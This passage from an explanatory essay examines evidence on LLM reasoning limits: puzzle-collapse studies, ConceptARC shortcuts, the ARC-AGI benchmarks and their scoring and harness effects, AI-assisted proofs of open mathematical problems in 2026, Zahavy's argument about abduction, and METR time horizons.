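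The blogger Sean Goedecke questioned whether the collapse shows a fixed limit, since a model may stop working on a tedious task that it could continue. That would fit the shrinking number of reasoning tokens, but stopping early would still be a practical weakness in a system meant for long tasks.

### Repetitions and newer models

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at a Spanish robotics centre repeated Apple's Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing experiments. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, they largely confirmed Apple's observations but disputed its interpretation of them.

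*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, each with five or more levels of difficulty. All six solved the first two levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. Across all the puzzles, GPT-5 Pro did best, with about 80% of its answers correct, and Gemini 3 Pro got over 70%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only model also in Apple's study, broke down much earlier on most tasks. The newer models still failed as the puzzles grew, though the strongest did so at higher levels of difficulty.

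Utsho and colleagues set out to test whether models reason or match patterns, assuming that real reasoning would get worse gradually and pattern matching would fail abruptly. The formula for compounding errors in their own paper undermines this test, because it predicts an abrupt failure on the Tower of Hanoi even for a model that applies the right rule almost perfectly.

A more direct test is to keep the model and change how it works through the puzzle. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this with 20 disks, which need 1,048,575 moves. Its system called the model separately for each move, gave it the current position but no history, and sampled answers until one led by a set margin of votes. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

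When errors are independent, voting on each move can make a long run far more reliable without improving the model's skill at any single move. Suppose a model picks the wrong move 1% of the time, and it is always the same wrong move. If voting continues until one answer is four votes ahead, the wrong one wins about once in 96 million decisions, and the chance of a flawless million-move run is about 99%.

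Voting works less well on other puzzles. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), a study from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, gave models the strategy for both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and measured the errors at each step. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's errors were spread out, and no step went wrong more than 8% of the time. In Checker Jumping, most steps were almost free of errors, but the model got a few steps wrong more than half the time. Voting cannot fix those steps, because the wrong answer usually wins.

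The models failed at the hard steps because they miscopied long rows of identical checkers. When copying a row, o4-mini tended to leave one out, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might help. They also had models look several moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed, and combined predictions made from neighbouring positions. With 12 checkers on each side, voting alone raised o4-mini's success rate from 0% to 16%, and their method raised it to 56%.

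### Right answers for unintended reasons

The puzzle studies are about whether a model that fails might still be reasoning. The opposite worry is that a model can succeed without using the idea a test was meant to measure. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* using ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles related to the ARC-AGI benchmarks but simpler. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. There are 30 puzzles for each of 16 basic concepts, such as inside and outside.

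The researchers tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, asking each model for a rule in words as well as the finished grid. They presented the puzzles both as images and as text, with a number standing for each colour. They compared the models' answers with those from an earlier study in which people had seen the puzzles as images.

| Solver | Text | Image | Image, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
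| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| Humans | not tested | 73% | not tested |

On text, o3 scored slightly higher than the human participants. Beger and colleagues then judged whether each rule captured the intended concept. About 27% of o3's and Gemini's correct answers to the text puzzles came with a rule that was wrong or worked for an unintended reason, compared with 19% of Claude's and about 7% of humans'. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by colour number, and removing the first two. This fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. The colour numbers are arbitrary labels, so a rule that depends on them could fail if someone renumbered the colours.

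The gap between humans and models may be smaller than it looks. The researchers could not classify about another 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers, so the human figure could in principle be as high as 26%. People also saw images, and might have found number-based shortcuts too if they had worked from text. The written rules seem to be a reasonable guide to how the models got their answers, since they matched the grids in over 90% of the cases checked.

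When the puzzles were presented as images, accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule. Using Python, o3 stated the rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%. Gemini stated it for 23.5% and produced the right grid for 5.8%. As in the Tower of Hanoi experiments, the models often had the right idea but failed to carry it out.

### Which claims survive

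Apple's central finding is correct. The reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out a few hundred dependent moves, and the token limit does not explain why they failed at eight disks. This was a weakness for developers who want a model to work unsupervised for long periods. The output format explains some of the other failures, including those on the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles and probably many of the copying mistakes in Checker Jumping.

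The claim of a fundamental barrier is much weaker. A language model inside a suitable harness can solve a 20-disk puzzle, which is evidence that current approaches are sufficient with additions. Stronger models can also carry out longer sequences without help, which is some evidence that scaling is sufficient. But both results concern tasks where the procedure is already known, so they do not show that a model can find a procedure for an unfamiliar problem.

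ConceptARC is more relevant to that ability, and its finding about shortcuts is harder to dismiss, because scoring only the final answer cannot reveal shortcuts. Beger and colleagues did not test newer models, so it is still unclear whether today's much higher scores on such puzzles come from using the intended concepts.

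## The ARC-AGI benchmarks: from near zero to near the ceiling

ConceptARC is a simpler relative of ARC-AGI, a series of three benchmarks that test whether a system can solve problems unlike any it has practised. For years, ARC-AGI provided some of the best evidence that LLMs could not do this. They scored almost nothing on version 1 until late 2024, and almost nothing on version 3 as recently as spring 2026. By December 2026, the top score on version 3 was 100%. How much we can conclude about current approaches from these scores depends on what the tests measure and how much of each score comes from the harness around the model.

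### Why Chollet expected language models to fail

Chollet released ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to test intelligence, which he defines as the efficient acquisition of new skills. Each task has its own rule, so remembering earlier tasks helps little. Each task also includes only a few examples of its rule, far too few for ordinary machine learning. The tasks rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the fact that objects persist and cannot pass through one another, and require no language or schooling.

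The puzzle below is in the same style as the real ones but much smaller. Real grids can be 30 cells wide. Each number stands for a colour, and 0 is an empty cell.

```
Example 1              Example 2              Test
0 0 0     0 0 0        5 0 0     0 0 0        0 2 0     ? ? ?
0 3 0 ->  0 0 0        0 0 0 ->  0 0 0        0 7 0 ->  ? ? ?
0 0 0     0 3 0        0 0 4     5 0 4        0 0 0     ? ? ?
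```

Two rules fit the first example: every coloured cell moves down one row, or every coloured cell falls as far as it can. The second example rules out the one-row rule, because the 5 drops two rows and the 4 stays where it is. In the test grid, two coloured cells share a column, which never happens in the examples. Someone who knows that solid things stack will put the 7 in the bottom row and the 2 just above it. Solvers get two attempts at each real task, and an almost correct grid scores zero.

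A computer can try to solve such a puzzle by searching for an explicit program, such as "in each column, move the coloured cells to the bottom and keep their order", or by using a neural network to predict the answer grid directly. The advantage of a program is that the computer can test it on the examples before using it. But the right program is hard to find, because 100 basic operations make 10,000 two-step programs and 10 billion five-step ones.

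Chollet proposes combining neural networks with program search, using a network to suggest which programs to try. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised pure deep learning for decades, also wants systems that combine networks with explicit symbols and rules. Researchers call such systems neurosymbolic.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report Chollet co-wrote for the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmarks, explains why he expected LLMs to fail. On this account, a model that answers without extended reasoning can only recall patterns from its training data and blend similar ones. More pre-training would improve it on tasks that resemble the data but help very little on new kinds of tasks. The prediction held for a long time. GPT-3 scored 0% on version 1 in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) quotes. The winner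 of the first ARC competition, in 2020, scored about 20% without an LLM, using brute-force search through programs made of handwritten operations.

### How o3 changed the picture

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on version 1 within the leaderboard's $10,000 spending limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the foundation tested o3 on 100 "semi-private" tasks, which it keeps unpublished but has to send to a company's servers during testing. Chollet said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no GPT model had before.

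The high score from o3 cost $4,500 per task, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the benchmarks. A year after o3's result, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for less than $12 per task.

Chollet's prediction about pre-training has held up fairly well. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* report, models without test-time reasoning still did poorly on version 1 in March 2026. So ARC-AGI-1 is evidence that bigger pre-training runs alone are not sufficient, but it doesn't count against reasoning models, which are also LLMs and solved it.

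The models may also have had more practice than the test's designers intended. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that the training data of the o3 version tested in 2024 included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. This was allowed, since the foundation publishes many tasks for practice, but the human participants needed no such practice. Later models showed stronger signs of familiarity with ARC. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

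The foundation suspects that such models have trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles. A developer could ask a model to invent tasks, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning and repeat this millions of times. The hidden tasks would then resemble ones the model had trained on, even though they were never published.

### Three versions of the test

The foundation has responded to progress by making new versions. The human times in this table are averages for the first two versions and the median length of an attempt for the third.

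| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | November 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Infer a rule, usually of one or two steps | Infer a rule with several dependent steps | Learn to win a game without instructions |
| Grid | Up to 30 × 30, 10 colours | Up to 30 × 30, 10 colours | 64 × 64, 16 colours |
| Human time | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 7.4 minutes |
| Score | Share of exact answers | Share of exact answers | Actions used, compared with people |

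Version 2 keeps the format but makes the rules harder to find by brute force. For example, a rule may apply differently in different contexts, or a step may depend on the result of an earlier one. The foundation often says that humans can solve 100% of the tasks, which means that at least some people solved each task, but Vahdati and colleagues report that the average participant scored 60% on version 2.

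At first, AI scores on version 2 depended heavily on money. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 competition, which limits computing power, scored 24% at $0.20 per task. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% at $13.62 per task. Vahdati and colleagues found that every type of system scored lower on version 2 than on version 1, and took this as a sign of "fundamental limitations" in combining known operations in new ways. They asked whether expensive models were closing the gap or only hiding it with scale.

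Version 3 replaces the puzzles with simple games. The player sees a grid and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody explains what these actions do or how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter with it.

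There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for the competition.

### How version 3 counts actions

The score for version 3, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), rewards finishing levels in few actions. If h_l is the human baseline for level l and a_l is the number of actions the AI took, the level score is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

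The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished that level. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so for an AI that finishes k of a game's n levels, the game score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first term stops very fast play on early levels from making up for missing later ones. The overall result is the average across games. (The equation printed in the April report puts the 1.15 inside the square, but the report's text and ARC Prize's current documentation both give 1.15 as the maximum level score.)

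Suppose an AI plays a game with five levels and fails to finish the last one.

| Level and weight | Human actions | AI actions | Level score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (capped from 1.56) | 1.15 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | unfinished | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 4.9 out of a possible 15, so the game score is 32.7%. An AI can work out most of a game and still score below a third. But the squared penalty does not explain the lowest results. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so any level it finishes is worth at least 0.04. A model that finished every level at the slowest permitted pace would score 4%. The best model at launch scored 0.51%, so it must have left nearly all the levels unfinished.

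A score of 100% is also higher than most people would get. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the baseline was even higher until April 2026, set by the second-best human. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this baseline depended too much on luck, because one unlucky early choice could ruin an otherwise good result.

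The RHAE formula leaves out thinking time, money and previous experience. An AI can reason for any length of time between actions without lowering its score. Chollet's definition of intelligence includes how much practice a system has had, but RHAE does not account for how many similar games a model was trained on. It measures how efficiently the finished model learns a game, which is only part of Chollet's definition.

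### From 0.51% to 100% in nine months

The table shows results for commercial models on hidden games. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long histories.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51% | not reported |
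| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Progress was slow at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, no better than the models tested when the benchmark launched. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol set a record of 7.78%, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 soon roughly quadrupled to 30.2%.

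ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, called it "a meaningful step change" in a comment that OpenAI published with the model. Astra was cheaper to run with more reasoning because it needed fewer moves. On the standard harness, the full test cost $48,090 at medium effort and $26,098 at maximum effort.

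Astra still cost much more than a person. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, which comes to roughly $20 a game.

The foundation's annual competition tests something different, because entries must run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results the foundation released on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the version 2 track with 91.25% on the private tasks, up from 24.03% the previous year. Three other teams passed 85%. The research group Tufa Labs won the version 3 track with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize for that version remains unclaimed.

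Chen's result largely answers the question Vahdati and colleagues asked. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the computing budget for competition entries as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents a task. At that price, a high score on version 2 cannot come from spending heavily on each task, though it can still depend on expensive pre-training, which does not count towards the budget.

### What the harness contributes

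Astra's score differs by 37 points between the two harnesses. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July, when it investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but did badly at simple games. The official harness kept the model's past moves and brief notes but deleted its private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. One frame has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 frames, while a late level in one public game takes around 50 actions. OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's earlier reasoning, and compaction replaces a long history with a summary. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many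 tokens.

OpenAI ran that experiment and had an interest in the result. But the foundation's later tests of Astra and Gemini found large gains from similar features on hidden games, so the effect is not limited to public games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet acknowledged that letting companies use different settings makes comparisons less equal, but he considered this acceptable as long as they report the settings and the cost.

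There is a good case for counting the adapter scores. Human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and deleting a model's reasoning takes that memory away. The adapter also adds no human knowledge about the games. But the standard harness lets a model keep notes, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% that way, so part of the gap comes from models recording too little of what they have learned. The adapter scores are evidence that current methods are sufficient with a small addition, at least on this benchmark.

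The foundation keeps harnesses designed for these particular games off its official leaderboard. It hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another, because the harness added a strategy that helped with only some games.

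### Writing the rules of a game as a program

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, the most impressive specialised harness, and compares it to the way a physicist works. The model first decides what the objects in a frame are and which of their properties matter. It then writes the game's rules as a program that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Schema tests the program against what has happened so far, and the model revises it if a prediction is wrong.

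Suppose pressing a key has moved a red block one cell to the right each time. The model writes that rule into its program. If the block then stops beside a grey cell, the program has predicted wrongly, and the model might add a rule that grey cells are walls. Once the program reproduces every move so far, the model can test long sequences of actions in it and play only the one that works. This suits RHAE particularly well because moves tested in the program do not count as actions.

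With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 38.3% under OpenAI's two settings. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored about 99%. Neither result used new model weights. But any game that scored below 80 was replayed by a stronger model or at a higher reasoning setting, and only the better score counted, so the totals are somewhat higher than a single attempt would give.

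A public-set score also cannot show that a method works on unfamiliar games, because the method's designers can study the public games while building it. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human moves. The same limitation applies to the result in Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a software developer's account of an agent that wrote 734 scripts across the 25 public games.

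It is unclear whether the public or hidden games are harder. The foundation's April report describes the hidden games as much harder, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public ones as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.78% on the hidden ones with the official harness, which fits the April description better.

The competition provides better evidence that writing programs helps with unseen tasks. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system based on an open LLM, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. For version 2, several agents separately write and test programs that transform the grids, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. For version 3, each agent tries short batches of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. The system's best entries scored 87.22% on version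 2 and 75.56% on version 3, both on the competition's public leaderboards rather than the private ones that decided the prizes. Frieder attributes these scores to a combination of many improvements, including reinforcement learning and ways of fitting a large model onto small hardware, so program-writing explains only part of the result.

### Do the results vindicate Chollet and Marcus?

If explicit rules explain the gains on ARC-AGI, the critics were right about what LLMs lacked. LLMs did badly while they answered from learned patterns alone, and improved once they could form a hypothesis and test it. Schema greatly raised scores by making the model's hypotheses explicit and checking them with ordinary software. Even without such a harness, Astra turned unfamiliar games into what the foundation calls "compact symbolic world models", writing the mechanics as logical rules and inventing its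 own shorthand for tracking the state of a game and planning moves.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) tests the combination of the two approaches more directly. Its solver, AlexNot, contains no neural network. It uses evolutionary search and built-in detectors for core concepts to look for short programs that reproduce the examples. It solved 13.33% of version 2's public tasks for $0.000035 per task. Combined with the neural system that had won the 2025 competition with 24%, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. The two methods therefore seem to solve partly different tasks, though the size of the gain is uncertain because the 24% and the 31.53% may come from different sets of hidden tasks.

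The other reading is that LLMs have learned to write the programs themselves. In Schema and in Frieder's system, the model infers the rules and writes the code, and the only separate symbolic part is an ordinary programming language. Handwritten operations, which the winning entry in 2020 relied on, may now be a handicap. ARC Prize's account of an earlier prize round describes an agent from Tufa Labs that wrote its own Python code. The team reported that hand-crafted tools made the agent perform worse, and that the gains came from better base models and image processing.

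The foundation's own tests support this reading more strongly. Its policy is to give models no tools by default, not even code execution, and to disclose any exceptions. So Astra apparently wrote its rules as text and applied them itself, without running code. On the standard harness, the best score rose from 0.51% to 81.2% between March and December as developers released stronger models.

The second reading fits the evidence better. A system clearly handles unfamiliar problems better when it has explicit rules it can test, which supports part of what Chollet and Marcus have argued. But the results give little support to the claim that AI systems need separate built-in symbolic machinery, because LLMs can learn to write such rules and can often follow them unaided. Marcus could reply that an LLM with a code interpreter is already neurosymbolic. That is a reasonable use of the word, but his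 proposal would then describe current systems and would no longer be a reason to think them insufficient.

Neither reading settles how Astra got so good. A developer could train a model on thousands of invented games, as the foundation suspects developers did with the earlier puzzles. The jump from 7.78% to 62.7% between July and September could come from a general improvement in learning, practice on similar games, or both. Even with heavy practice, the skill would still have some value, since the model had to work out each hidden game from scratch. But the scores would be weaker evidence of how Astra would cope with a kind of task nobody had prepared it for.

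### What a full score means for AGI

The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. By that standard, a perfect score on one family of games would fall far short of proving that a system is AGI. The *ARC-AGI-3* report argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know enough about it and can get exact feedback on whether their answers are correct. It says human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of a field in this way. Chollet and his co-authors also wrote that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still well out of reach.

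They wrote this before Astra, but the foundation's position has changed less than the scores have. It treats ARC-AGI as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and people and expects to replace the test whenever AI catches up. With the December results, it announced that ARC-AGI-4 would follow in early 2027 and target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones.

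Critics call this moving the goalposts. The research company Forrester makes this complaint about independent experts, and Marcus in particular, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in September that AGI had arrived, Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester agrees that Huang never defined the term, but points out that Marcus had helped write one definition of AGI and then turned to a list of ten harder requirements from a bet.

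The complaint is only partly fair to the foundation, which has said openly that its target moves. Such a series of tests can show what people still do better than AI, and new versions are the only way to keep looking for those things. But the history of the series is a reason to interpret low scores carefully. An AI system first scored about 85% or more five years after the release of version 1, about 11 months after version 2, and, with the provider adapter, less than six months after version 3. If models score near zero on ARC-AGI-4 next year, that will show what they cannot yet do, but it will be weak evidence that current approaches can never do it.

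## Open mathematical problems and long research tasks

ARC Prize wants its next benchmark to test invention, which many critics see as the real weakness of language models. They argue that an LLM recombines what it has read and cannot come up with a truly new idea. In 2026, AI systems proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics and took on longer and longer research tasks. These results test that objection. They also help show whether current approaches are sufficient for research, which matters because a system that can do original research might discover whatever those approaches lack.

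### Zahavy's argument that language models can't jump

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes the objection precise. The paper begins with a letter in which Albert Einstein drew discovery as a cycle. In this cycle, a scientist starts from experience, jumps to a set of axioms, deduces their consequences and compares those with experience.

Zahavy sorts these steps using three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Peirce distinguished. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If copper conducts electricity and this wire is copper, then this wire conducts. Induction finds a rule in many cases. If every copper wire so far has conducted, then copper conducts. Abduction proposes an explanation for a surprising result. If a plastic thread conducts, perhaps it has copper inside. Abduction can also mean inventing a new rule. Zahavy argues that LLMs have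 mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction.

The main example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced it, because the data gave almost no reason to look for a new theory. Newton's laws were extremely accurate, and astronomers blamed the one known anomaly, a small drift in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction error would have had almost no error to reduce. Deduction could not have produced the theory's axioms either, because it has to start from axioms. Zahavy believes that Einstein found them by imagining physical situations, which led to the idea that acceleration mimics gravity. On this account, AI will need world models that simulate the physical world consistently before it can do the same.

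Zahavy concedes that a modern LLM might notice that Newton's physics contradicts the accepted theory of light, and that if someone gave it the assumptions Einstein had in 1915, it could plausibly derive the rest. So even a spectacular proof does not refute his argument if people supplied the axioms and the question. But *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) quotes his view that mathematicians also need the jump, though they make it in "the abstract landscape of formal systems". A proof therefore does count against his argument if it contains ideas that routine deduction would not have reached.

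### What was new in the proofs of 2026

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected this maximum to grow only slightly faster than n. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the model built its counterexample with ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, so they evidently understood the idea and found it useful.

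The Unique Games Conjecture is about puzzles in which each constraint links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It states that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which almost all the constraints can hold at once from puzzles in which almost none can. This means that an efficient method for doing so would also solve a huge class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. The conjecture also implies limits on many other problems. For example, an algorithm from the 1990s can divide a network into two groups and cut at least 87.8% as many links as the best division. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any more than that is NP-hard.

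OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture in October. It also released a version in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction, according to the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). People had posed the question in 2002 and worked out what would follow from an answer.

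Another OpenAI result contradicted what many experts expected. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the obvious way takes about n³ operations. Researchers had spent decades reducing the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many thought the true value was 2. As Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4 in October and a proof in November that no method can do better. Outside researchers have independently reproved the October result, and the November paper includes a Lean proof of the exponent. A system that could only repeat the views in its training data would probably have tried to prove that the exponent was 2.

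People were more involved in the most famous proof of the year. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a standard estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began with an easier version of the problem and steered the work towards a setting where two ideas might be combined, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof is therefore better evidence of what a strong mathematician can do with an AI than of what the AI could have done alone.

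Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, says this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers, and within a day the two organisations that look after Lean and its main library declared "full confidence" in the proof. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that experts also have to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one they care about, because a proof-checker cannot check whether a formal statement means what people take it to mean. They only need to read the statement and its definitions to do this, a tiny part of the 17 million lines.

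Understanding the proof will take much longer. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that Claude's version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it unreadable. But human experts have unpacked the proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI's AI proved in October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, called that proof the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years. He predicted that people and AI together might prove the full hypothesis by 2050, but the full proof came in November.

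### What a proof shows about generality

These results refute the simple version of the objection. The unit distance counterexample combined existing ideas, but nobody had combined them in 80 years, and mathematicians regard such connections as creative when people make them. The new construction in the Unique Games proof is even harder to dismiss as something the model had read. Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* lists ten more problems that an OpenAI model had solved by August, on subjects from quantum games to group theory.

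Zahavy's narrower claim holds up better, since people had posed all these problems precisely and the models worked within existing mathematics. But the proofs do expose a weakness in Zahavy's three categories. Deduction can confirm that a construction works, but the rules of logic allow endless valid steps and do not indicate which object to build. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities* similarly argues that none of the three kinds of inference can explain by itself where new mathematical content comes from. AI has already made a jump if inventing a construction counts as one, and a standard that counts only new axioms would exclude most human mathematicians too.

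Other replies question whether the jump needs a simulated body. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) accepts that physical imagination may have been enough for Einstein but doubts that every discovery requires it. One possible exception it gives is recognising that two separately developed structures are the same. The unit distance result looks more like this kind of discovery than like Einstein's, because it depended on a link between two fields, not on physical sensation.

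*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tried to measure the jump directly. It gave models a partly specified mathematical structure to complete, with constraints that ruled out the usual answer and left only one correct alternative. Several models gave up the usual answer and found the correct one, which is some evidence against the idea that LLMs always fall back on familiar patterns. But the researchers supplied the constraints, whereas Einstein had to work out which constraints a theory of gravity should meet. The paper divides a jump into four steps, and the test covers only the first two.

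Outside mathematics, *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) notes that an AI system called Co-Scientist has generated scientific hypotheses, and that laboratory experiments confirmed selected predictions from them. Proposing a hypothesis to explain observations is abduction in Peirce's sense. Still, forming a useful hypothesis within an existing theory is a much smaller step than replacing the theory.

The bigger gap in the evidence concerns work that a program cannot check, such as a lawyer's strategy or a company's reorganisation. Mathematics suits current methods unusually well because a program can check a finished proof, so developers can reward correct work in training and discard failed attempts afterwards. A list of proofs also omits the problems that the models tried and failed to solve, so it is little help in estimating their success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble with the games in ARC-AGI-3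 showed that skill at mathematics does not guarantee skill elsewhere.

### How METR measures time horizons

Results on open problems show how good an AI's best work can be, but an economic definition of AGI depends more on how much ordinary work the AI can finish. The best-known measure of this is the time horizon, which the evaluation nonprofit METR introduced in March 2025. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model has an even chance of completing.

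METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's 50% horizon, the curve has the form

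$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where p is the probability that the model succeeds and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Take a horizon of 27 hours and, for simplicity, a β of 1. The model would then complete 80% of tasks that take a person about 7 hours, half of those that take 27 hours and 14% of those that take 167 hours.

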